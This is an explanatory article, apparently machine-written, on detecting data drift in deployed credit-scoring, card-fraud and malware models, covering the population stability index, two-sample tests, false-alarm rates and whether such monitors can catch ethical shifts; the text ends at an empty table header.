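# Drift detection for machine learning in finance and cybersecurity, and why it misses ethical change

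## How deployed models in finance and security go out of date

Drift detection checks whether the data reaching a deployed machine-learning model still resemble the data it was trained on. Banks use it for models that help decide who gets a loan and which card payments look fraudulent. Security companies use it for models that separate malicious software from harmless software. These are all supervised models, which developers train on past cases with known outcomes and operators then apply to new cases whose outcomes are not yet known. A model stays the same until it is retrained, but customers, criminals and the economy change in the meantime.

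Drift checks mostly use simple statistics. An operator computes a number from recent data, compares it with the same number from a reference sample (usually the data from model development) and raises an alert when the difference passes a threshold. The changes this number can detect depend on the data used to compute it, and the available data depend on when the operator learns the actual outcomes, which can take years in lending.

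### A scorecard, a fraud model and a malware model

A credit scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several attributes, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of default. The scorecard in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) starts everyone at 385 points. An average credit history of more than about 80 months adds 8 points, one of less than about 59 months subtracts 13, and using more than about 59% of the available revolving credit also subtracts 13. The true outcome is whether the customer defaults, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) defines as missing three payments in a 12-month cycle. A lender that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5% therefore has to wait a year to check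 whether about five of them defaulted. Other lenders wait longer, because the most widely used credit scores, according to *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), predict a delinquency of 90 days or more within the next eight quarters. The cut-off is a convention, so the "true" outcome depends partly on the bank's choice, and *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019) repeats an older argument that the resulting split into good and bad borrowers is arbitrary.

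Card fraud moves faster. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system based on the one their industrial partner runs. Its classifier estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent from the amount, merchant and time, and from the cardholder's habits, such as average weekly spending and the location of the last purchases. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, so they get the highest-scoring payments and phone the cardholders to ask about them. For all other payments, the bank waits for customers to dispute a charge and counts the payment as genuine if nobody does so within a set time, such as a month. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the wait on a real system. The issuer had blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most of the rest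 within a week to ten days.

A malware classifier labels a suspicious file as malicious or harmless based on its features, often ones that software can extract without running the file. Botacin and Gomes, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, put the accepted false positive rate at around 1% or less, because users tend to remove a security product that blocks their legitimate programs. The true outcome comes from a slower and better inspection by a sandbox (an isolated machine that runs the file and records its behaviour) or a human analyst, and files queue for both. Early labels are sometimes wrong, and analysts correct them later. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on Android malware, cites older estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps to the Google Play Store each day and that an average company can manually review about 80 samples a day. Reviewing 10,000 apps would take such a company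 about 125 days.

### What can change

Write X for the inputs (the applicant's attributes, the features of the payment or file) and Y for the true outcome. The joint distribution of the two splits into factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$$

Drift is any change in P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) after deployment. P(X) describes the mix of cases that arrive. P(Y|X), which the model is trained to estimate, describes how likely each outcome is for a case with given inputs.

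A toy scorecard with a single attribute, whether the applicant's credit history is short or long, can show the main kinds of drift. The figures are invented.

| | Applicants with short history | Default rate, short history | Default rate, long history | Default rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At development | 50% | 8% | 2% | 5% |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 8% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Label shift | 51.6% | 15.5% | 4.1% | 10% |
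| Concept drift | 50% | 12% | 2% | 7% |

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. In the table, the lender has perhaps started to advertise to students. It now has more risky customers, but the scorecard still estimates each customer's risk correctly. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that was developed mostly on men and is now applied to a higher share of women. In security, an example would be a new phone function that thousands of honest developers build into their apps. The typical file then looks different, but a file with any given features is as likely to be malicious as before. Covariate shift is not always harmless, since the new cases may fall in a region where the model had few training examples.

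Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In lending, a downturn that hits all borrowers alike raises the default rate without changing the characteristics of defaulters. In security, a campaign that spreads familiar malware raises the malicious share of incoming files. Accuracy claims depend heavily on this share. *TESSERACT* (2024), which uses a dataset of 259,230 Android apps, 10% of them malware, identifies unrealistic malware proportions as one of two biases that make published classifiers look much better than they are in practice.

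Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now implies a different outcome. In the table, applicants with short histories have become riskier, although the mix of applicants has not changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a less obvious example. Suppose a scorecard treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk, and a new lender then runs a marketing check on the whole population. This adds an enquiry to everyone's file without changing their risk. They treat this as a measurement problem, but under the definitions given here it is both covariate shift and concept drift, because three recorded enquiries now mean what two used to mean. In security, the textbook case is mimicry. As *DRMD* describes, malware authors copy the features of harmless apps until those features no longer indicate a clean file.

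These kinds overlap, which the neat definitions tend to hide. By Bayes' rule

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

so a change in P(Y) alone will normally alter P(Y|X) too. In the toy example label shift multiplies the odds of default by the same factor, about 2.1, for short and long histories alike. The ranking of applicants survives and the stated probabilities do not. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, make the general point that a change in any one of these distributions brings a change in at least one other. Where the whole change comes from P(Y), "label shift" is the more exact name.

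### A term with too many meanings

The literature uses "concept drift" for nearly everything above. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, credits the term to Schlimmer and Granger's 1986 work and sees no practical need to separate "real" drift, in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift in the inputs. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, describe the field's terminology as "non-uniform and inconsistently applied" and call any change in P(X,Y) concept drift. A later review that shares Žliobaitė's title, *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), uses the same broad definition because more and more publications do. *Frouros* (2022), which documents a software library for drift detection, uses the term only for a change in P(Y|X). *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines "real drift" as a change in P(X|Y) instead.

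Related terms are also used inconsistently. "Concept shift" can mean a change in P(Y|X), but some papers that Bayram and colleagues list use it for any sudden change. Bayram and colleagues use "prior probability shift" for a change in P(Y), while Webb and colleagues report it as a common name for a change in P(Y|X).

From here on, "concept drift" means only a change in P(Y|X), and "drift" alone covers the other kinds. The distinction matters because a method that its inventors advertise as a concept drift detector may respond only to changes in P(X), and a bank that buys it for its name will wrongly believe it is protected against changes in P(Y|X).

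### Pace and cause

In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a point in time. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) cites the Covid-19 pandemic's effect on consumer behaviour as a possible cause. In gradual drift, cases from the new distribution appear among the old ones, rarely at first and then more often. Žliobaitė points out that the first few are easy to mistake for noise. A new card-fraud trick that spreads from one gang to the next would follow this pattern. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns. Cardholders buy more during the holidays, and buy different things, so an operator who compares every December with a reference sample from June should expect an alert every year. Whether to call this drift is a matter of taste. Žliobaitė excludes seasonal change only when its timing is known for certain.

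The cause of drift matters at least as much as its pace to the people who have to respond. A recession changes who repays loans, and a new version of a phone's operating system changes what ordinary apps look like, but nobody intends either change to defeat a model. Fraudsters and malware authors change their methods to evade a classifier, and can keep changing them until it fails. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) accordingly places adversarial drift in the fraudulent class, while genuine customers change their habits for their own reasons. The same statistic may move by the same amount whether or not the change is adversarial, so an operator cannot identify the cause from that number alone.

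### Input monitors and performance monitors

Most established drift detection methods use one of two kinds of statistic. An operator computes an input monitor from inputs or scores alone, and a performance monitor from the model's errors once the true outcomes are known.

A bank can run input monitors on this morning's applications, and du Pisanie and colleagues explain that such checks are popular in credit scoring because they give some indication of drift before the outcome period is over. But these monitors don't measure P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) endorses the view that, without labels, only a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, is detectable. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tested this by corrupting outcomes in one direction while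 leaving the input distribution unchanged. Its set of input monitors detected the change in 0% of cases in all five monitoring windows. This result is expected, since a statistic computed from unchanged inputs has nothing to respond to, but it shows that a cleverer combination of input monitors would not solve the problem.

Drift is also hard to detect in less extreme cases. Frauds made up about 0.2% of the payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. If every fraudster switched methods overnight and honest customers behaved as before, at most about one payment in 500 would look different.

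Input monitors can also raise false alarms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, and Bayram and colleagues both warn that a distribution can shift without harming the model's accuracy. The statistic also cannot distinguish a real change in the applicants from a change in how someone records their data. Some methods estimate accuracy from inputs and scores before the outcomes arrive. They count as input monitors here because they also use no current outcomes and must rely on an assumption about P(Y|X) instead.

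Performance monitors detect when a model's performance drops, whichever distribution caused it, but they only cover cases with known outcomes or labels. Last month's loans have no outcome yet, and most of the files in the analysts' queue have no confirmed label. The applicants whom the bank turned down will never have an outcome, a gap that *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) classes as censoring by the model's own decisions. An error rate also contains no information about the inputs, so when it rises the operator still has to find out what changed.

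### Ethical shift

None of these terms is a moral one, but lenders are accountable for more than accuracy. Du Pisanie and colleagues mention in passing that the law usually keeps race and gender out of credit scorecards. That is an example of a standard, which is a stated legal or moral rule that people use to judge whether decisions or outputs are acceptable. The ethical content of a model's decisions is how well they meet such a standard. It includes who is affected by the errors, the grounds for the decisions and, for a system that writes text, what the text endorses. An ethical shift is a change in ethical content, whether the model, the population or the standard has changed.

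A card issuer might wrongly decline 100 payments a day, 50 from each of two customer groups that make the same number of payments. Its stated rule is that neither group should have a much higher rate of wrong declines than the other. Six months later the total is still 100 a day, but 80 come from one group and 20 from the other, which is an ethical shift under that rule. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated a similar change in a fraud model, where false declines moved between customer segments while the overall decline rate and fraud losses barely changed. It notes that such a change can expose a firm to liability under fair-lending rules. An ethical shift can also come from outside the model. If a regulator rewrote the rule, the same decisions might become unacceptable even with the split still at 50 and 50.

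*Responsible Design Patterns for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) lists "ethical drift detection" among the duties that follow deployment, and assigns part of this task to data-drift monitoring, which is supposed to identify shifts that may introduce bias. Others claim that input and performance monitors do not capture ethical shifts. This could mean that no such monitor can, because the quantities it uses lack the relevant information. It could also mean only that the monitors banks and security teams usually run do not, in which case a different statistic, or the same statistic computed separately for each group, might be enough. The question is whether the claim is true in either sense, and for which ethical shifts.

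## The population stability index in credit scoring

The most common input monitor in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which a lender can compute long before it knows who will default. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, who also popularised two limits, 0.10 and 0.25. Below 0.10 the lender takes no action, between the two limits it investigates, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the scorecard.

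### From scores to a single number

To compute PSI, an analyst first sorts the reference scores and cuts them into bins. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for a statistics package, describes a typical procedure with about ten bins, each holding roughly 10% of the reference cases. Tied scores go into the same bin, and a last bin that comes out less than half full joins its neighbour. The analyst then counts the new scores in the same bins without moving the boundaries. If *e* is a bin's share of the reference sample and *a* its share of the new one, then

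$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a fall in one bin cannot cancel a rise in another. Here is an invented example with four bins.

| Score bin | Reference share | New share | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Second | 25% | 22% | −0.03 | −0.128 | 0.0038 |
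| Third | 25% | 27% | 0.02 | 0.077 | 0.0015 |
| Highest | 25% | 31% | 0.06 | 0.215 | 0.0129 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.0294 |

The total of about 0.029 is well below 0.10, so the lender would treat the population as stable.

The formula has a respectable origin in information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from *e* to *a* is the average of ln(a/e) over cases drawn from *a*, and it measures how poorly *e* describes them. It usually gives a different value when the two distributions swap places. Adding the two directions removes the asymmetry:

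$$\sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{e_i} + \sum_i e_i \ln\frac{e_i}{a_i} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

In the example, each direction contributes about 0.0147. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) sets out this identity and uses the sum's older name, the Jeffreys divergence. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) describes PSI as the asymmetric version but gives the symmetric formula.

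PSI is symmetric, so it does not show whether a portfolio has become safer or riskier. Folpmers (2021), in *Probability of Default*, gives an example with ten rating grades, ordered from the safest loans to the riskiest. Over a year, the two safest grades shrink from about 21% of the portfolio to about 15%, and the riskier grades grow. The PSI is only 0.0435, and the reverse shift would give the same value. Folpmers accepts this because banks measure accuracy separately, but he objects that PSI ignores how risky each grade is. The outflow from grades 1 and 2 adds 0.020 to the index and the inflow into grades 6 and 7 adds 0.013, although migration between risky grades matters far more for losses and required capital.

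PSI also ignores the order of the bins, since it treats every variable as a set of unordered categories, as Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. New shares of 31/27/22/20 in the four-bin example would also give 0.029, although the scores would have fallen instead of risen.

### One feature at a time

A bank can also apply the formula to individual features, such as income, to find out which ones shifted. In PDtoolkit, a package for the programming language R, the same function works on a model's score and on a single feature. Its help page, *Population Stability Index (PSI)*, calls the feature-level version the "characteristic stability index".

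*CredWise* (2026), a paper on credit-risk assessment, compares loans from 2007–2016 with loans from 2017 and 2018. The PSI of revolving credit utilisation (how much of the available credit a borrower uses) was 0.097 in 2017 and 0.331 in 2018, so this feature went from "stable" to "substantial change" in a year. The PSI of the interest rate rose from 0.074 to 0.153, while that of annual income stayed below 0.01. *CredWise* cautions that these figures do not establish what caused the shifts or that accuracy fell. Interest rates, for example, depend partly on the lender's own pricing.

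Feature-level and score-level results can differ. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a scorecard with ten features and 10,000 customers. In one experiment, they moved 10% of customers from two credit enquiries to none, which lowers risk, and 20% from having no credit card at another provider to having one, which raises it. The feature-level indices were 0.095 and 0.205, but the index for the predicted default probabilities was only 0.019 because the changes largely offset each other. The average default probability fell from 9.92% to 9.69%.

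In another experiment they shifted six features by five percentage points each, four of them towards higher risk. The average default probability rose to 10.67%. None of the six features had a PSI above 0.025, and the index for the predicted probabilities was 0.0055, lower than in the experiment where risk barely moved. A bank that watched only for values above 0.10 would have missed this change in both the features and the predictions.

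The PSI formula can compare any two distributions, not only an old and a new one. Sudjianto and Burakov show that "information value", which banks use to choose features for a scorecard, is PSI computed between borrowers who repaid and those who defaulted. They also compute it between demographic groups to measure how strongly a feature separates them. An ordinary stability check doesn't compare groups because it pools all applicants at each date.

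### Where the limits come from

The limits are conventions and vary between sources. MathWorks added the function *risk.validation.populationStabilityIndex* to MATLAB in 2026, with the usual limits of 0.10 and 0.25 and no adjustment for sample size. Its documentation cites the European Central Bank's instructions for reporting validation results. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2. Sudjianto and Burakov give 0.02 and 0.10 for PSI and attribute the accepted ranges to long experience across credit portfolios. But du Pisanie and colleagues list 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 as the customary limits for information value, so this experience may come from a different task.

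Folpmers notes that banks must report to supervisors on the stability of their ratings, though they are usually not required to use PSI. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, writes that a high PSI can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve. Yurdakul objects that banks use PSI limits without considering how often those limits would cause a false alarm or miss a real change.

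Both error rates depend on the sample size. Suppose that nothing has changed and the new applicants come from exactly the reference distribution. Their shares will still differ slightly from the reference shares by luck, so PSI will be above zero. For small differences, ln(a/e) is close to (a − e)/e, and therefore

$$\text{PSI} \approx \sum_i \frac{(a_i-e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

For a fixed reference distribution, this is Pearson's chi-square statistic, a standard measure of fit, divided by the number of new cases. With *n* new cases, *m* reference cases and *B* bins, PSI in a stable population follows approximately

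$$\text{PSI} \approx \left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

where the last factor is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is B − 1. Du Pisanie and colleagues credit the result to Yurdakul and his adviser, Joshua Naranjo, who recommend limits that depend on the sample sizes and the number of bins. PDtoolkit offers such limits as an alternative to the fixed ones. The table shows what the formula implies for ten bins and a very large reference sample.

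| New cases | Average PSI with no change | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 |
| 100,000 | 0.00009 | 0.00017 |

A lender with 50 new cases should therefore expect a PSI of 0.18, well into the "investigate" range, even if the population has not changed. With 10,000 cases, a PSI of 0.01 is far larger than chance would produce, yet the usual rule counts it as stable. The 0.10 limit is equivalent to a 5% significance test only with about 170 new cases. In the four-bin example, chance alone would give a PSI of 0.029 on average with 100 new applicants, but with 1,000 it would produce a value that high only about once in half a million samples.

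Simulations agree with the formula. Du Pisanie and Visagie drew a million samples from an unchanged population at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 customers, and PSI never reached 0.10. Potgieter and colleagues looked at smaller portfolios, which they show are common in the public reports of three South African banks. With 50 borrowers in ten equal categories and no change, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of a million simulated samples. The chi-square approximation predicts about 19%, so it somewhat understates the rate at this size. The simulated rate was 2.3% with five categories and zero with 500 borrowers.

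Potgieter and colleagues repeated the simulation with a real shift, for which the true PSI was 0.10. With ten categories, the index reached 0.25 in 54.6% of samples of 50 borrowers and in 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the 0.03% as a failure to detect a moderate shift. That seems a little harsh, because a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the true 0.10, and at that value Lewis's rule calls for investigation, not a new scorecard. The result for small samples is much more damaging, because more than half of those portfolios would trigger a rebuild that the rule does not recommend for a shift of this size.

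Sudjianto and Burakov propose a different correction, in which they divide PSI by a standard error they derive and compare the result with a normal distribution centred on zero. This cannot work as a test for no change, because PSI is never negative and so cannot follow a distribution that takes negative values half the time. The chi-square result is the appropriate one.

Empty bins cause a separate problem, because PSI is infinite when a bin has cases in one sample and none in the other. This happened in simulations by du Pisanie and colleagues when a few customers fell into the top bracket for outstanding balance, which had been empty at development, even though the underlying distribution of balances had not changed. Potgieter and colleagues avoid infinite values by leaving out any bin with no new cases, but then a category that disappears completely adds nothing to the index.

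### How much change is acceptable

Replacing the 0.10 threshold with a chi-square limit controls the false alarm rate, but in large samples the test can reject stability over very small changes. Du Pisanie and Visagie took 100,000 customers in ten equal buckets and changed one bucket's share from 10% to 9.5% and another's from 10% to 10.5%. A test at the 1% level rejected stability in 99.9% of simulations. They reasonably expect most practitioners to consider such a change trivial.

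The test is doing its job here, but it answers a question that a bank has little reason to ask. No two years' applicants come from exactly the same distribution, so a sufficiently large sample will always lead to rejection. The bank wants to know whether the change is big enough to affect its losses or prices. Du Pisanie and Visagie therefore let it choose a tolerance and measure the largest relative change in any bucket:

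$$T = \max_i \frac{|a_i - e_i|}{e_i}$$

With a tolerance of 20%, a bucket that held 10% of customers at development may hold between 8% and 12% now. Sampling noise raises the limit for T above the tolerance in small samples. In simulations with ten buckets, where the bank lends to the best six, the limit was 43.0% for 1,000 customers, 27.2% for 10,000 and 20.7% for a million. It makes sense to leave out the other four buckets because a shift among people who will not get a loan costs the lender nothing.

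This measure can give a different result from PSI. If one of ten equal buckets falls to 5% and another rises to 15%, PSI is 0.055, which is no problem under the usual rule, but T is 50%. T can also give false alarms when a category is small. In the later simulations by du Pisanie and colleagues, an income group with about 3% of customers grew by 0.7 percentage points through chance alone, which put T at 24%, above the tolerance.

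The fixed limits make more sense when the question is how much change is acceptable. In a sample of 100,000, chance adds almost nothing to PSI, so a limit of 0.10 in effect limits the size of the shift. With ten equal buckets, it allows every bucket's share to move by about three percentage points, from 10% to 7% or 13%. That may be a sensible tolerance for some products, but as Potgieter and colleagues object, Lewis did not connect the limits to any defined amount of change or to its cost.

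Their own proposal, the Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS), uses the sum of squared differences given above, (a − e)²/e, which is close to PSI when the shift is small. The main innovation is in the limits. A bank chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any category's share, and a multiple of it, Mδ, that it considers serious. The statistic then gives a green, amber or red result. To set the limits, the method uses the non-central chi-square distribution, which describes the statistic when the population really has shifted. For an even number of categories, the largest shift within the tolerance has the size

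$$\lambda = n\,\delta^2 \sum_i \frac{1}{e_i}$$

Potgieter and colleagues set the red limit so that a population in which every share has moved by δ gets a red result 5% of the time. They set the green limit so that a population in which every share has moved by Mδ, with M = 2 here, gets a green result 10% of the time. Simulations with 100,000 samples per setting came close to both rates.

Potgieter and colleagues then tried the method on anonymised credit models from a large South African financial company. One portfolio had 50 borrowers in five categories, with 10 expected in each and actual counts of 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. Its PSI was 0.310, which is red under Lewis's limits and green under Yurdakul and Naranjo's, while the PRS gave amber. Part of this disagreement arises because Potgieter and colleagues applied the Yurdakul–Naranjo limits as if the reference sample also had only 50 cases,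 while their own method treats the reference shares as exactly known. With a very large reference sample, the 1% Yurdakul–Naranjo limit would fall to about 0.27 and the portfolio would be red.

Another portfolio had 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories, each with an expected share of 5%. The actual shares ranged from 4.4% to 5.7%. The PSI was 0.0045, which is green under both sets of PSI limits, but the PRS result was red.

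That red result follows from how they choose δ. They recommend a fixed multiple of the sampling error, 0.7 standard errors in these applications, so the tolerance shrinks as the portfolio grows. With ten equal categories, it is 0.94 percentage points for 500 borrowers and 0.47 for 2,000. The same change can therefore be acceptable at a small bank but unacceptable at a large one, even if it has the same effect on the loss rate. Testing for exact equality has much the same problem. They tie δ to the sampling error because their approximation holds only for shifts of roughly that size.

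A bank could instead choose the tolerance based on its costs. Potgieter and colleagues show that if no category's share changes by more than δ, the portfolio's average default probability changes by at most δ times the sum of the categories' default probabilities. For five grades with default probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, which add up to 30%, a tolerance of one percentage point limits the change in the average to 0.3 percentage points. The bank could simulate the matching limits, as du Pisanie and Visagie do, without relying on the approximation.

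### Changes that leave the index at zero

Better limits cannot recover information that binning has removed. Du Pisanie and Visagie give an example in which ten equal bins change to 5%, 15%, 5%, 15% and so on. PSI is 0.275, high enough to suggest building a new scorecard. If the bank had merged neighbouring pairs into five bins, each would still hold 20% and PSI would be zero. PSI also misses any other movement within a bin, such as applicants in the lowest income bracket becoming poorer.

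Feature-level indices also miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of applicants have a short credit history, and half also use most of their available credit. When the model is developed, these traits are unrelated, but later they always occur together. Each feature still splits 50/50, so both indices are zero, although the share of applicants with both risk factors has doubled from 25% to 50%. The score-level index would probably detect this change, because more applicants now have very high or very low scores.

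It would not catch every case. Suppose three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, carry equal points, and each is present in half of applicants throughout. At first, A and B always occur together and C is independent of them. Later, B and C always occur together and A is independent of them. The distribution of total scores stays the same, so the index is zero for each feature and for the score, even though the mix of applicants has changed.

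Like any input monitor, PSI also misses changes in P(Y|X), which du Pisanie and Visagie say they leave to other measures. The toy scorecard from the previous section shows how misleading the index can be.

| Type of drift | Applicants with short history | Default rate overall | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At development | 50% | 5% | – |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 6.8% | 0.42 |
| Label shift | 51.6% | 10% | 0.001 |
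| Concept drift | 50% | 7% | 0 |

PSI triggers an alert only in the covariate shift, where the scorecard still estimates each applicant's risk correctly. It is about 0.001 when the default rate doubles under label shift, and it does not change when applicants with short histories become 50% riskier under concept drift.

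## Statistical tests for changed inputs and their false alarms

A significance test replaces PSI's conventional limits with a probability. A two-sample test compares the reference sample with a batch of new data and returns a statistic and a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. An operator who raises an alert whenever the p-value falls below 5% can expect about one false alarm in every 20 tests on unchanged data. Like PSI, a test that uses only inputs or scores cannot detect a change that affects only P(Y|X).

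### Five ways to compare two samples

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature or score. For every value x, it takes the share of cases at or below x in each sample, and the statistic is the largest gap:

$$D = \sup_x \left|F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

In the earlier PSI example, four equal score bins changed to 20%, 22%, 27% and 31%. The cumulative shares at the bin boundaries fell from 25%, 50% and 75% to 20%, 42% and 69%, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is at least 0.08. With a very large reference sample, a gap of 0.08 is significant at the 5% level with about 290 new cases. Unlike PSI, the test needs no bins and takes account of the order of the values. It is weak at detecting changes in the tails, as noted in *Distribution Shift*, DataEval's guide to a software library. If the riskiest 1% of applicants grew to 3%, D would be only 0.02,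 and a lender would need about 4,600 new cases to detect the change.

For categories, such as employment status, analysts use the chi-square test. It compares each observed count O with the count E that the cell would hold if both samples had the same proportions:

$$X^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Suppose that 1,000 old applicants include 600 employees, 300 self-employed people and 100 people without work, and 1,000 new ones include 560, 310 and 130. X² is 5.46 and the p-value is 6.5%, so there is no alert. With twice as many applicants in each sample and the same percentages, the p-value falls to 0.4%. The result depends on the sample size as well as the size of the change. The p-value also becomes unreliable when some categories have very few expected cases.

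The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other, or, as Bruin (2025), in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, puts it, how much "work" the transformation takes. For a single feature it is the area between the two cumulative curves:

$$W = \int \left|F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|\,dx$$

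If every applicant's income rises by €1,000, the Wasserstein distance is €1,000. A bank can interpret that more easily than a PSI of 0.08, but it can't use the same threshold for income and age. Outliers also have a large effect. A single income mistyped as €100 million among 10,000 applicants adds about €10,000 to the distance. To get a p-value, an analyst can run a permutation test by pooling the two samples, splitting them at random many times and counting how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the observed one.

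Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead of single features. It needs a kernel, a function k that gives a pair of cases a similarity close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. With x and x′ drawn from the old data and y and y′ from the new,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if old and new cases are, on average, as similar to each other as cases within the same sample are. A permutation test supplies the p-value. MMD can detect changes in how features combine, but comparing two samples of 10,000 cases involves about 200 million pairs, and the analyst has to choose the distance at which two cases stop counting as similar. Features with large values dominate the distance between cases unless the analyst rescales them.

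The last method trains a classifier to tell old data from new. The analyst splits both samples in half, trains on the first halves and measures accuracy on the second. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. With 200 held-out cases, half of them old, an accuracy above roughly 56% is significant at the 5% level. The cases the classifier most confidently labels as new also show how the data changed.

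Some classifiers miss changes that others can detect. In the previous section's example, the combinations of three yes-or-no features changed while PSI stayed at zero for each feature and for the score. A classifier that considers combinations could separate old from new applicants with 75% accuracy, but a plain logistic regression, which adds up the features' separate effects, would stay at 50%.

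### *Failing Loudly* and later comparisons

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published an influential early comparison, *Failing Loudly*, using a collection of handwritten digits and another of small photographs. They added noise, rotated images or removed examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. The best method overall ran a KS test on each output probability of the image classifier. It detected 47% of shifts from 100 new images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 21%, 51% and 67% at the same sample sizes. The best version of MMD detected 43% from 100 images and 61% from 1,000, and was too slow to run on 10,000.

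This is convenient for banks and security teams, which already store their models' scores. But small shifts are harder to detect. When only a tenth of the images changed, the best method detected 25% of shifts from 100 images and 54% from 1,000, and frauds make up far less than a tenth of card payments. Rabanser and colleagues concede that inputs can change while the model's outputs stay the same. They consider this unlikely without an adversary and do not offer the method as a defence against one, which limits its use against fraudsters and malware authors.

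Comparisons on real data are harder because nobody knows exactly when the drift began. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) avoids this problem by adding artificial drift to seven real data streams, for instance by swapping class labels or shuffling features. Bruin cites a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues in which detectors' reliability varied significantly between real datasets, so the 2018 ranking may not hold for loan applications.

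Bruin's own study used eight years of Amazon reviews and a recommendation model. Simple distances between embeddings (the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent its inputs) gave a signal an average of 87 days before performance dropped. Measures that compare whole distributions, such as Wasserstein and MMD, often gave a signal only after the drop but raised fewer false alarms.

### Fourteen features, thirty days

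A 5% false alarm rate applies to one test. If a bank tests 14 independent features on unchanged data, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

This bank should expect false alarms on about 15 days out of 30. Real features are correlated, which changes the exact figure but does not remove the problem.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 14 features, a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.05/14, or about 0.36%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%, even if the features are correlated. Over a 30-day month, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 78% if the days are independent. Keeping the chance for the whole month to 5% requires dividing by 420, the total number of tests.

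The drawback is lower sensitivity. The table shows the gap D at which a KS test raises an alarm with 200 new cases and a very large reference sample.

| What the 5% covers | Level for each test | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 0.096 |
| 14 features on one day | 0.36% | 0.126 |
| 14 features on 30 days | 0.012% | 0.156 |

DataEval offers a less strict correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. It suits an analyst who wants a list of features to investigate and can tolerate a few false alarms.

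### Singh's experiment

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tried to measure false alarms under daily monitoring. Singh used about 30,000 records with 14 features from Adult Income, a public census dataset, and drew a random batch for each of 30 simulated days, so the underlying distribution stayed the same. The simulation was repeated with five random seeds. The detectors were PSI with a limit of 0.2, KS, MMD, a logistic regression trained to tell old data from new, and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two distributions directly. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm for three of these detectors. It also gives the number that the chi-square approximation predicts for PSI, assuming that the features are independent and that an alert on any of the 14 counts as an alarm.

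| Batch size | PSI, predicted | PSI, reported | KS, reported | MMD, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
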